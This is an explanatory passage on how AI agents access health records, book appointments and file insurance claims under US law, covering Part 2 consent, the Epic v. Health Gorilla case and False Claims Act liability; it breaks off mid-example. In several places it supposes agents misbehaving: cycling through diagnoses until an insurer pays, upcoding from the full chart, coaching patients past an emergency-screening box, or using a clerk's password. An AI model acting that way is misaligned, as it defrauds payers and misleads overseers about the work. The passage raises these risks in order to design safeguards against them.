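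A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records from federally assisted substance-use treatment programs. It generally requires the patient's written consent to disclose them, even for treatment, except in medical emergencies. Under revisions that took full effect in February 2026, a patient can give one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A hospital that receives records under such a consent can mostly handle them like other health information, but it may not use or disclose them in legal proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a court order.

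An agent can't identify these records by their type. Methadone in a medication list may come from an addiction program that Part 2 covers, or from a doctor who prescribed it for pain. Both entries are MedicationRequest resources, and the same scope gives access to both. The agent needs information about where the entry came from and what the patient agreed to.

State laws restrict more categories of information, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy rules in force. New York has special rules for HIV information. California requires companies that store providers' records to be able to separate information on abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care from the rest of the record and limit who sees it. An agent that serves clinics in several states cannot rely on a single nationwide scope, because the right rule depends on the patient and recipient.

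Patients can also restrict some disclosures. If Mr. Pruitt pays in full for a test himself and asks the organisation not to tell his insurer about it, HIPAA generally requires the organisation to comply. The result stays in the chart, where Dr. Haddad's agent may read it for treatment but may not quote it in a prior authorization request.

Security tags, which mark parts of a record as sensitive, could help an agent determine what it may read. The federal certification program for EHRs has included criteria for sending and receiving tagged summaries, but a new rule removes those criteria on December 28, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Vendors can keep the function. A hospital that wants its agent to obey tags will have to ask whether its EHR supports them and test that they are still attached when the record reaches the agent.

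### Records requested as "treatment"

A hospital can check its own agent's stated purpose against the appointment list, but when a request comes from another organisation, the record holder often has little more than the requester's word. Two national frameworks carry many of these requests between organisations. Private organisations created Carequality, and Congress provided for the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). TEFCA connected more than 100,000 organisations by autumn 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *TEFCA Surpasses 1.7B Health Data Transactions*.

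A company joins a record-sharing network through an intermediary that is supposed to vet it, and each request it sends states a purpose. Participants generally have to answer requests made for treatment, but they can decline many of those made for payment or operations. A requester who wants records for some other reason therefore has an incentive to give "treatment" as the purpose.

Epic and four health care organisations allege that several companies did this on a large scale. In January 2026 they sued Health Gorilla, one of the intermediaries, and some of its customers in federal court in California. They claim that the customers improperly obtained nearly 300,000 patient records and marketed some to lawyers looking for clients, as MedCity News reported in *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026). The complaint also describes shell websites and false provider identifiers,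 and alleges that the companies added "junk" documents to records to look like working clinics.

TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that one customer, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's users in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, while sending far fewer back. Epic treats this imbalance as a warning sign because a clinic that treats patients normally produces records of its own. The sign is reasonable but not proof, since a legitimate chart-reading agent that collected outside records every night and returned nothing would show much the same pattern.

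Health Gorilla (2026) rejected the allegations and said it had suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of them. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that Epic had turned a dispute about network governance into a federal lawsuit. More broadly, the same record can serve several legitimate purposes over time, and National Law Review's *Interoperability Meets Litigation* (2026) warns against treating every disagreement about what counts as treatment as fraud.

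That objection is weaker for GuardDog Telehealth, another customer. In March 2026 it admitted in a court filing that it had planned to provide remote care but that this "did not happen", and that it had instead requested medical records, summarised them and given them to law firms. Under the judgment it accepted, GuardDog paid no damages, but it had to delete the records within a week and may never again request any through either framework, as Keeler set out in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. Days later, one of its owners said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that the patients had signed authorizations and that the purpose had been treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the filing.

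GuardDog fetches a chart and summarises it, just as Dr. Haddad's agent does on Monday evening. The difference is that Dr. Haddad is about to examine the patient.

The allegations about SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, concern identity as well as purpose. According to Epic, someone used SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory to take more than 100,000 records. SelfRx's founder swore that the company had requested records for only 21 patients and that he did not know who took the others. Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx, as Olsen reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (2026). If the founder is right, a valid network identity did not establish which company was requesting the records.

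The rest of the case is still pending, according to Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, which mentions no ruling on the motions to dismiss. Patients have also brought class actions, and in August 2026 a federal panel assigned nine of those suits to one judge in Florida. The panel said in its *Transfer Order* (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, 2026) that it intended to add Epic's case, subject to objections from the parties. Some of the patients are also suing Epic and the hospitals that released the records for allegedly doing too little to stop improper requests.

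The organisation should let an agent give "treatment" as the purpose of a request for outside records only when the agent can identify a relevant appointment, referral or admission, and should keep that evidence with the request. If the agent needs an outside record only to support a claim, the purpose is payment, even if the other hospital can then refuse.

### Refusing an outside agent

A hospital can decline to buy an agent, but it has less freedom to refuse when a patient or another provider uses one to request records. An EHR vendor also has less freedom to refuse when a hospital customer wants to connect one. HIPAA permits most disclosures for treatment without requiring them, but federal information blocking rules restrict refusals. They prohibit practices likely to interfere with accessing, exchanging or using electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice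 or an exception covers it. The rules apply to health care providers, developers of certified health software and information networks. Developers and networks can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A provider is liable only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable, and may then lose some Medicare payments.

Several exceptions could justify turning an agent away:

- The privacy exception applies when a legal condition is missing, such as the patient's consent under Part 2.
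- The security exception covers measures that address a specific risk, if the organisation applies them consistently and without discrimination.
- An organisation may act against an outside application that is slowing down its systems.
- Under the infeasibility exception, it may refuse a third party that wants to change records. An EHR vendor can't use this against a hospital that it serves as a business associate.

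A blanket ban on AI agents fits none of these well. A hospital has a stronger case if it refuses any software, including AI agents, that can't identify whom it acts for. The draft standard for Permission Tickets lets each record holder decide whether to admit AI agents, but a US hospital would have to follow these rules in deciding.

In December 2025, the federal health IT office released its HTI-5 proposal, which would have amended the definitions of "access" and "use" to include automated means, "including autonomous AI systems", according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It would also have removed the exception for third parties that want to change records, and narrowed or removed others, because the office believed EHR developers could misuse these exceptions to hold back competitors.

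The final rule, published in late October 2026, adopted none of these changes. Legal 500 notes that the existing duties still apply when automated technologies are involved, and that federal investigators are pursuing a number of information blocking cases. The amendment might have settled whether a hospital interferes with access when it refuses a doctor's agent but lets the doctor download the same record by hand. Under the current wording, the hospital can at least argue that the doctor still has access.

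Developers of outside agents have a good argument about competition. Epic sells its own agents and controls many of the connections that rival products need. A vendor that can label a rival's agent unsafe while admitting its own under easier conditions has a conflict of interest. Particle Health, a company that retrieves records for its customers, has sued Epic for monopolization. A federal judge allowed its main claims to proceed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*, but the judge decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

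Hospitals reply that they bear the consequences of a bad connection. Trinity Health and Reid Health joined Epic in suing over the records that left through the exchange networks, and patients are now suing both health systems for releasing those records. Hospitals face more such suits if they check requesters too loosely and risk an investigation if they check too strictly. HTI-5 also made their checking harder by ending a requirement that certified software provide standardised information about its predictive AI tools. Hospitals and clinicians had objected that this would leave them to vet AI themselves.

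The developers' case is stronger when the EHR vendor has a competing product, and the hospitals' case is stronger when nobody can identify the requester. Both cases would be easier to judge if record holders published their conditions for agents and applied the same ones to their own vendors' agents. The office is still considering comments on the changes it left out and could bring those changes back in its next proposal, HTI-6, which may appear before the end of 2026.

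## How the agent books appointments under its own credentials

After Dr. Haddad orders Mr. Pruitt's follow-up echocardiogram, the agent still has to book a room and a sonographer. No clinician logs in for this, so the agent needs another way to prove its identity to the EHR.

### Logging in without a clinician

HL7's *Backend Services*, a companion to the SMART launch, sets out the usual way for an agent to get access under its own credentials. It uses OAuth's client credentials grant, in which a program proves its own identity to get an access token. No one approves the request on screen, so the organisation has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

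The agent's operator first generates a key pair. The agent signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The operator registers the public key with the EHR's authorization server, which assigns the agent a client ID. HL7's *Client Authentication* strongly recommends registering a web address where the server can fetch the current public key, so that the operator can replace an old key without registering again.

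After that, the agent gets a token as follows:

1. It writes a short statement of its identity, in the form of a JWT, and signs it with the private key.
2. It sends this signed assertion to the authorization server, along with the system/ scopes it wants.
3. The server checks the signature against the registered key. It also checks that the assertion has not expired and that nobody has used it before, which stops a thief from replaying a copy.
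4. If the organisation has already authorized those scopes for this agent, the server returns an access token.

Decoded, Tuesday's assertion might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "booking-agent",
  "sub": "booking-agent",
  "aud": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "exp": 1796745840,
  "jti": "one-time-id-58213"
}
```

The agent is both the issuer and the subject. Dr. Haddad, who was the subject of Monday's delegated token, is not named here. The "jti" claim is a one-time identifier that lets the server detect replays, and the expiry time can be at most five minutes in the future.

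The access token should also last no more than five minutes. HL7 advises against refresh tokens here, since the agent can sign a new assertion instead. So if an administrator disables the agent's registration, its access ends within minutes. The private key has no such time limit, and a thief who copied it could book and cancel appointments as the agent until somebody replaced it. The key, like an access token, should therefore stay out of the language model's reach. For Amazon's appointment agent, AWS supplies the web address of the public keys, which suggests that Amazon holds the private key and the hospital depends on Amazon to protect it.

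### Shared accounts and separate identities

Many organisations let several programs share one service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey in which 43 percent of organisations used a shared or generic service account for AI agents, and 52 percent used an identity for the application or workload. More than two-thirds could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). The survey was not specific to health care, so hospitals may do better or worse.

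Suppose a hospital runs its booking agent, its text reminders and its laboratory interface through one account. The account needs every permission that any of the three programs needs, so the booking agent can read laboratory results. If one of the programs cancels 200 appointments overnight, the EHR's log won't show which one, because all three use the same account name. The hospital can stop that program only by shutting off the account, which also stops laboratory results from arriving.

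If each agent has its own identity, the hospital can limit the booking agent to booking and shut it off without shutting off the others. Epic also says credentials should be unique to each customer organisation, so that a vendor that loses one hospital's credentials does not expose the other hospitals.

An agent with a separate identity can still have too much access. In the *Epic on FHIR Integration Guide* from Vital, a health software vendor, the hospital links Vital's client ID to a background user whose permissions typically cover results, notes, medications and the problem list. Vital's product may need all of this, but a hospital that copied these settings for a booking agent would give it access to most of the chart.

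### Booking the echocardiogram

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that publishes guides for combining health data standards, has a trial-stage guide to booking over FHIR. IHE's *Scheduling* builds on earlier work by the Argonaut Project and defines three main operations: $find lists possible appointments, $hold reserves one briefly and $book confirms it. Mr. Pruitt telephones on Tuesday afternoon, and the agent answers:

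1. He gives his name and date of birth. The agent searches for a matching Patient resource and texts a code to the mobile number in it, which he reads back. If the search finds no match or several, the agent passes the call to a clerk.
2. The agent finds Dr. Haddad's order, a ServiceRequest resource that specifies the kind of echocardiogram and when it is due. A list written by the laboratory's staff matches each kind of order to a visit type, so the agent does not have to guess one from the conversation.
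3. It looks up the laboratory's Schedule resource and searches for free Slot resources in early June. A Slot holds a time, its status and sometimes the services it suits, but no patient's name. On a server that supports $find, the agent can ask for suitable appointments directly.
4. Mr. Pruitt likes the sound of Wednesday, June 9, but wants to check with his wife. The agent uses $hold to keep the time free for a few minutes. IHE makes this operation optional, so some servers won't offer it.
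5. The agent calls $book. The server checks again that the staff and equipment are free, then creates an Appointment resource with the status "booked" and a link to Dr. Haddad's order.
6. The agent texts him the date, the time, where to report and a number to call.

Each step needs only a small permission:

| Step | Least permission | What a broader permission would add |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient | system/Patient.s, returning only identity and contact details | With "u", changing the phone number that receives the codes |
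| Choose the visit type | system/ServiceRequest.s, limited to echocardiograms | Seeing every patient's orders, including HIV tests |
| Find a time | system/Schedule.s and system/Slot.s | With "u", closing a clinic or opening extra slots |
| Hold the time | $hold, one slot per patient | Tying up a whole day's schedule |
| Create the appointment | system/Appointment.c, or $book for new bookings only | Moving or cancelling other patients' visits |
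| Notify the patient | One message template, sent to the number on file | Sending any text to any number |

The list of permissions in the Argonaut Project's *Argo-Scheduling Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* is longer because it also covers people who are new to the organisation. It includes creating Patient resources and creating or updating insurance coverage, which an agent that books only for existing patients does not need to do.

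The $hold and $book operations are hard to limit. SMART's scope letters don't cover named operations, so the hospital must find out which scope its server requires for each. IHE's *OperationDefinition* (2024) also lets a program move or cancel appointments through $book. An agent that can call $book can therefore move or cancel appointments too, unless the server checks whether each call books, moves or cancels.

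To save time, an administrator might grant the booking agent system/*.rs. HL7's *App Launch* uses that scope as its example for exporting all the data on a server. With it, the agent could read Mr. Pruitt's old notes on depression and the charts of patients Dr. Haddad has never met. Only the organisation's own policy for the agent would still limit its access. Even the narrower system/Appointment.rs reveals who is visiting which clinic.

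### How a booking affects care

The Appointment resource in HL7's FHIR specification has fields for priority, the reason for the visit, the referral behind it and instructions for the patient. A mistake in any of these can harm someone before the visit takes place, even though HL7 describes appointments as "Administrative only" and expects the clinical implications to come with the visit itself.

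If Mr. Pruitt mentions on the phone that he has started waking up breathless, the agent should stop booking and transfer him to a nurse, without trying to judge how serious the symptom is. His valve may be getting worse, and an appointment in June may be too late.

The agent must also book the right type of visit, because the preparation differs. A patient can usually eat before an ordinary echocardiogram, in which a sonographer moves a probe over the chest. In a transoesophageal echocardiogram, a doctor passes the probe down the throat, so the patient must fast beforehand and, after sedation, needs someone to take him home. If the agent confuses the two, it will send Mr. Pruitt the wrong instructions, and the laboratory may have to turn him away.

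IHE makes the scheduling server responsible for rules about the type, length and order of appointments. The rules are safer there than in the language model's instructions, because the server won't offer an appointment they exclude, even if a caller persuades the model to ignore them. The agent still has to recognise what the rules don't cover, such as the breathlessness.

TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* describes a pilot in which Community Health Network, a health system, used AI agents from the software company Qualtrics at its urgent care centres in Walgreens stores. When a patient gives up on booking online, the agent asks how far they will travel and when they are free, then suggests alternatives. During the pilot, some patients turned out to be stuck because they had missed a box confirming that their symptoms were not an emergency,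 and the agent now directs them back to it. This helps people who overlooked the box, but an agent that pushes too hard to complete bookings could coach someone with chest pain into ticking it. The health system reports about 4,300 views a month and 95 percent satisfaction, but neither figure would reveal such a case.

An appointment at an HIV clinic or an infusion centre can also disclose a diagnosis, even if the reason field is blank. Calendar software may show the appointment's description in the subject line of an invitation. The agent's messages should therefore use neutral wording, such as "Building C, second floor", and omit the clinic's name. Preparation instructions can go in the patient portal, behind a login.

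### Four kinds of booking error

Double booking can happen when two programs find the same free slot at the same time. The final check in $book prevents this as long as the agent waits for the server's reply before confirming the appointment to the patient. HL7's *Resource Slot* allows several appointments in one slot, for example for a group session, so a shared slot isn't always a mistake. An agent can also book the same patient twice if the server's reply is lost and the agent retries. Before retrying, it should search for that patient's existing appointments around the date.

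Booking for the wrong patient is harder to spot because the schedule looks normal. If the agent picks the wrong Mr. Pruitt, one man gets a reminder for a scan he doesn't need and the other misses his. The agent should book only when exactly one patient matches on at least two identifying details. The server should also reject the booking if the order and the appointment are for different patients, which catches the mistake even if the agent's check fails.

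Mass cancellation is a risk mainly because the agent works so fast. A clerk who starts cancelling the wrong clinic will probably learn of the mistake from a confused patient after a few calls. An agent that misreads "clear Dr. Haddad's Thursday" could cancel all of the doctor's Thursday appointments until summer in under a minute. The hospital should make cancelling a separate permission and cap how many visits the agent can cancel in an hour, with a person's approval required above the cap. These limits work better than restoring appointments afterwards, because other patients may have taken the times.

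The agent can allocate appointments unfairly even when no single booking is wrong. If it phones down a waiting list and gives each cancelled slot to the first person who accepts, it favours people who can answer the phone at work and who speak a language the agent handles well. The hospital can rank the list by clinical priority and waiting time, give people a few hours to reply, and reserve some slots for patients whom staff book by hand. It should also compare waiting times by language, insurance and booking method, since nobody will see the pattern in individual appointments.

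### Measured results

The published results for booking agents mostly concern time on the phone. In November 2026, Amazon expanded its Connect Health agents so that a patient can book a visit, request a refill and ask about parking in the same call. According to AWS figures reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026), calls at UC San Diego Health fell from an average of four minutes to about three, and 30 percent fewer callers hung up before getting help. In some departments the drop was 60 percent.

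These figures come from the vendor but are plausible, because checking a caller's identity is repetitive work that software does quickly. They don't measure whether callers got the right appointment. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the same product since June 2026 to verify patients on thousands of calls a week. Temple plans to add prescription management, password resets and general information, a list that does not include booking.

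To measure how well its agent books appointments, a hospital should count the appointments staff later had to move, the patients who arrived unprepared and the urgent callers the agent failed to transfer. AWS says its agents transfer urgent calls, frustrated callers and anyone who asks for a person. Amazon's developers also use fixed rules for some situations that require a person, and a hospital can test those rules more easily than a model's judgement.

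### Callers who pose as patients

A former partner often knows a patient's name, date of birth and address, and might use them to pose as the patient and learn where the patient will be on Wednesday afternoon, or cancel a scan out of spite. IHE warns that scheduling data can also put staff at risk, because it may include practitioners' home addresses and phone numbers.

The agent should therefore vary how strictly it checks a caller's identity with the request. A question about opening hours needs no check. Before it reads out or cancels an existing appointment, the agent should send a code to the phone number already on file. It should never send the code to a new number the caller provides. A familiar voice is weak evidence of identity, since software can imitate one convincingly.

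Some people have good reason to call on a patient's behalf, such as a daughter who manages her father's appointments. The hospital can record her as his representative and send the code to her phone. Patients without a mobile phone need a clerk who can verify their identity another way, or the code requirement will shut out some of the oldest and sickest patients.

### Patients' own AI agents

The caller may also be software. Since August 2026, Google's Gemini has been able to book visits through Zocdoc, an online booking company with more than 200,000 health care providers (TechTarget, *Zocdoc, Gemini deal lets users book appointments in the chatbot*). Zocdoc then opened its booking system to other companies through an API and an MCP server (TechTarget, *Zocdoc opens appointment scheduling architecture to health partners*). On December 3, Meta's assistant Muse gained the same ability, and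 it can also check some patients' insurance deductibles (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*).

In October, Zocdoc invited all AI agents to use its platform. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that agents must register and obtain the patient's consent before they book or cancel. The company says traffic from agents had grown nearly 30-fold since July, but it gives no starting figure, and agents can add to traffic without booking anything.

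Oliver Kharraz, Zocdoc's chief executive, argues for admitting agents in *will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* (2026). He argues that a chatbot can recommend a doctor, but it can't check whether that doctor accepts the patient's insurance or is free on Thursday unless it connects to a reliable booking system. Without one, he says, patients will get confident answers based on out-of-date web pages. Kharraz has an interest in this, because providers pay Zocdoc a fee for each new patient it brings them.

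Zocdoc also reports that bookings rose 600 percent at Blue Shield of California, an insurer that uses its system, and that the average wait fell to six days, compared with 31 days nationally. The comparison is weak evidence of faster care because people who book online can choose among doctors with openings, while the national figure includes patients waiting for a particular doctor.

A stronger argument is that agents can improve access to care. An agent can wait on hold for a patient who is deaf, exhausted or at work, and can keep looking for an earlier appointment after the patient has given up.

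Hospitals still have reasons to be wary. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reported that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. A hospital cannot easily tell whether a patient sent an agent, and Zocdoc's rule leaves it to the agent to obtain consent. An agent might also confirm that symptoms are not an emergency without asking the patient. If thousands of agents watch for cancellations day and night, people who book by telephone will rarely get the freed slots.

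Building an agent addresses only some of these concerns. Epic launched Emmie in August 2025 to help patients with tasks like scheduling in its MyChart portal. The newer Ask Emmie can also answer health questions using the patient's chart, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. A hospital that offers it knows which patient is logged in and controls the rules. But someone who already uses Gemini for everything else may not want a separate assistant for each hospital.

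Blocking is also hard to enforce. An agent that the hospital turns away can log in to the portal with the patient's password or call the front desk in a natural-sounding voice. The hospital is then dealing with the same agent without knowing it, and has lost the chance to limit what the agent does.

A better policy is to admit agents that identify themselves and to restrict what they can do. SMART already lets patients approve an app, so a patient could let an agent see and change only that patient's appointments, and withdraw the permission later. The hospital could text the patient to confirm each booking or cancellation, limit each patient to one held slot, and ask the patient directly about symptoms. It would still have to offer cancelled appointments to people without agents.

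## How the agent files insurance claims and who stands behind them

On Tuesday evening the agent has to get approval for Mr. Pruitt's June scan from his employer's insurance plan and bill the plan for that day's visit. It logs in with its own credentials for both tasks, but insurers pay health care providers, not software, so the provider organisation and Dr. Haddad answer for what the agent sends.

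### From eligibility check to payment

HIPAA requires providers and insurers to use standard formats when they do this business electronically. The standards body X12 publishes most of these formats, and billing staff refer to them by number.

| Step | X12 message | What it settles for Mr. Pruitt |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 270 inquiry, 271 response | Whether his plan is active and what he owes for a visit |
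| Prior authorization | 278 request and response | Whether the insurer approves the echocardiogram |
| Claim | 837 | What the organisation is charging for Tuesday's visit |
| Claim status | 276 inquiry, 277 response | Whether the insurer has received, held or decided the claim |
| Payment | 835 | What the insurer paid, what it didn't pay, and why |

Most providers send these messages through a clearinghouse, a company that checks their format and passes them to the right insurer.

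The eligibility check suits an agent well because the agent sends a name, a date of birth and a member number, and gets a structured answer. But the answer applies only to the date in the inquiry. Mr. Pruitt's deductible, the amount he pays before his insurance contributes, probably resets in January, and his employer may change insurers. An agent that checked in December has to check again before June 9.

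### Prior authorization before and after January 2027

The 278 message has existed for years, yet much of this work still goes through insurers' websites, fax machines and telephones. A federal rule, CMS-0057-F, requires many insurers to offer a FHIR interface for this work. According to CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, the requirement begins on January 1, 2027, though exact dates vary by type of insurer. The rule covers Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, plans on the federal insurance marketplace, and Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It does not cover drugs or employer plans like Mr. Pruitt's.

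HL7 has written three guides for the interface, and updated versions took effect on October 1, 2026, according to WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Together they work roughly like this:

1. When a clinician orders a scan, the EHR asks the insurer whether the patient's plan requires authorization for it.
2. The insurer supplies a form listing the documentation it wants, and software fills in what it can from the chart.
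3. The software submits the request. The insurer approves it and gives an end date, denies it with a specific reason, or asks for more information.

An agent can do the second and third steps under its own credentials, sending only the minimum necessary information. The form may require information that isn't in the chart, such as whether Mr. Pruitt's symptoms have changed since his last scan. The agent should then leave the field blank and ask Dr. Haddad, even though a language model can easily infer a plausible answer from old notes.

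An approval from December could lapse before the scan on June 9. The agent should compare the approval's end date with the scan date and, if necessary, apply again in the spring.

Since January 2026, most insurers under the rule have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days, though marketplace plans are exempt. The interfaces are behind schedule. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* describes a WEDI survey in which only one insurer in ten was completely ready and 17 percent had not started. Fewer than a tenth of providers had finished their side of the connection, which the rule doesn't require them to build.

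Mr. Pruitt's insurer may offer an electronic route anyway. TechTarget's *Payers promise standardized electronic prior auths* reported that in April 2026 several of the largest insurers promised to adopt a standard electronic process from January 2027, including for commercial plans. Cigna said it could cover more than 70 percent of prior authorization volume by the end of the year. CMS (2026) has also proposed making FHIR a HIPAA standard for these requests, which would apply to every covered entity that exchanges them electronically. Until then, an agent that works with many insurers will need the FHIR interface for some, the 278 for others, and a website or a clerk's phone call for the rest.

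### Turning the visit into a code

Before the organisation can bill for Tuesday's visit, someone has to translate Dr. Haddad's note into codes. One code gives the diagnosis, and another, from a list called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), describes the visit. For a returning patient, the most likely visit codes are 99213, for decisions of low complexity or 20 to 29 minutes of the clinician's time, and 99214, for decisions of moderate complexity or 30 to 39 minutes.

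If Mr. Pruitt's valve is stable and Dr. Haddad changes nothing, 99213 probably fits. If the leak is getting worse and she adjusts a prescription, 99214 does.

An agent that has read the whole chart can code a problem that the clinician did not address at the visit, a mistake that a clerk with only the visit note would not make. Mr. Pruitt's chart shows that he once had treatment for depression. Two stable chronic illnesses can count towards moderate complexity, so if the agent lists depression as a second current illness, the visit looks more complex than it was. The coding rules count only the problems addressed that day, and Dr. Haddad addressed Mr. Pruitt's heart. The coding task should therefore use Tuesday's note, and the agent should identify the sentence that supports each code.

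"Continue current medication" in a note can mean that the doctor considered the prescriptions or that she copied the line from the last visit. The agent should ask her which, but the wording of the question matters. "Did you review his medicines today?" is neutral, while "Add medication review to support 99214?" invites her to write whatever pays more. *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (Snell & Wilmer, 2026) reports that February 2026 guidance on Medicare Advantage from the health department's inspector general lists AI-generated prompts to physicians among potentially abusive practices. That concern is about prompts that lead to unsupported diagnoses, but a prompt about visit levels can distort a record in the same way.

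### Three identities in one claim

The agent then builds the 837. These simplified lines name three of the parties:

```
NM1*41*2*EXAMPLE CLEARINGHOUSE*****46*submitter-id~
NM1*85*2*EXAMPLE HEART CLINIC*****XX*clinic-npi~
NM1*82*1*HADDAD*****XX*haddad-npi~
```

Code 41 marks the submitter, which sends the file and may be the provider organisation, a billing company or a clearinghouse. Code 85 marks the billing provider, which requests payment. Code 82 marks the rendering provider, the clinician who gave the service. The letters XX mean the number after them is a National Provider Identifier (NPI), which identifies a clinician or provider organisation.

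The standard claim format has no field for the software that prepared the claim or chose its codes. It has a field for whether the clinician's signature is on file, but this normally refers to a standing arrangement, not a signature for each visit. The agent can therefore log in under its own name and submit a claim stating that Dr. Haddad examined Mr. Pruitt, without her ever seeing it.

The correct clinician to name on a claim can change from one service to the next. Dr. Haddad saw the patient on Tuesday, but a colleague may interpret the echocardiogram in June. On that claim the colleague is the rendering provider, and Dr. Haddad appears only as the clinician who ordered the scan. If the agent copies her name from the order into the rendering provider field, the organisation bills for work she didn't do, even though the scan took place and the price was right.

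### After the claim goes out

The clearinghouse and the insurer first report whether the file is complete and readable. The agent can then send a 276 every few days to check the claim's progress. It should not resend the claim just because it has had no reply, since the insurer may treat the second copy as a duplicate bill.

The insurer may also want records before it pays. The Argonaut Project's draft Permission Tickets include a ticket type for deciding claims, which can identify the visit in the provider's system. An insurer could use one to fetch the relevant records itself, so the agent would not have to choose what to attach.

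The final message, the 835, gives a coded reason for each amount the insurer didn't pay. Some denials are clerical, such as those caused by a mistyped member number, which the agent can correct. If the insurer says the diagnosis does not justify the service, somebody has to reread the note. An agent whose only goal is to get claims paid may instead try one diagnosis after another until the insurer accepts one, each time making a new statement about what is wrong with the patient.

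Under a regulation that Snell & Wilmer quote, a Medicare Advantage insurer must have a physician or another suitable professional review a request before it denies care as medically unnecessary. But HIPAA's transaction rules don't require anyone at the provider organisation to read a claim before it is submitted.

### How others may act for a provider

Giving the agent its own National Provider Identifier (NPI) would not help. The federal government issues NPIs to people and organisations that provide health care. Billing services and clearinghouses can't get one because they handle paperwork rather than provide care, and the agent is in the same position. It didn't examine Mr. Pruitt, so it can't be listed in the field for the clinician who did.

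Insurers have long let outside companies file claims for providers. Before Medicare accepts electronic claims, the provider signs an enrolment agreement and names any billing service or clearinghouse that will submit claims for it. Each submitter gets its own identifier, but the agreement makes the provider responsible for every claim that it, its employees or its agents submit. An AI agent normally files claims under one of these submitter identifiers, and the provider remains responsible for those claims.

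Insurers' websites, known as payer portals, usually give logins to individual employees of a provider, so an agent that types in a clerk's password is impersonating the clerk. The provider should ask the insurer for an account meant for software. If there isn't one, the agent can often get the same information with a 276 claim status request or a 270 eligibility inquiry, and a clerk can handle the rest.

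CMS has a separate arrangement called surrogate access, which lets a clinician or organisation have somebody else manage its Medicare enrolment and NPI record through the CMS Identity and Access system. The surrogate is a person, or an organisation that acts through named staff. This permission does not cover filing claims, so a billing agent has no use for it. Lending it would also be dangerous, because whoever controls an enrolment record can request a change to the bank account that Medicare pays.

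Medicare's rules on billing agents cover companies that collect money for a provider, not AI agents as such, but they affect how a vendor may charge. Under 42 CFR 424.73 and 424.80, a billing agent may receive a provider's Medicare payments only if its fee does not depend on the amounts billed or collected. The provider must also be able to change or revoke the payment instructions at any time. These conditions don't stop a vendor from charging a percentage if Medicare pays into the provider's own account. A hospital should still be wary of such a contract because it gives the vendor a reason to prefer visit code 99214 to the lower-paying 99213.

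### What counts as a knowing false claim

A false claim to Mr. Pruitt's private insurer would fall under contract law, state law and general fraud law. Many of Dr. Haddad's other patients are over 65, and their claims go to Medicare and come under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against overbilling the government.

The False Claims Act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3729*, applies to anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim. Mondaq's *Medical Necessity Under the FCA* explains that "knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, and that the government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence payment. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The statute sets that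 penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before inflation, according to the U.S. Code's *31 U.S.C. § 3729 False Claims*, and the 2025 adjustment raised the minimum to $14,308. The defendant can also be excluded from federal health programs, according to *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI* (2026), and for most hospitals exclusion would be worse than the fine.

A provider that honestly and carefully filed an incorrect claim has to correct it but has not broken this Act.

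Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whether a defendant knowingly filed a claim with a false code depends on what the defendant itself knew and believed when it filed. In that case, pharmacies had reported "usual and customary" prices to Medicare and Medicaid, and that phrase is open to interpretation. A lower court had held that a company could not act knowingly if its conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. The justices unanimously rejected this, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) describes.

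If the billing staff believed in March that the agent was choosing 99214 too often, the organisation cannot defend the claims by having a lawyer argue later that 99214 was a reasonable reading of the notes. An honest belief that the codes were right does protect the organisation, as long as it did not form that belief by avoiding the evidence.

### The defence that the software chose the code

UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, provides the best test so far. From November 2017 to March 2021, some of its hospitals automatically billed emergency visits under 99285, the code for the most demanding visits, if staff had checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there. The only exception was for stays under an hour. A patient with a sprained ankle who waited three hours and had four checks would have qualified.

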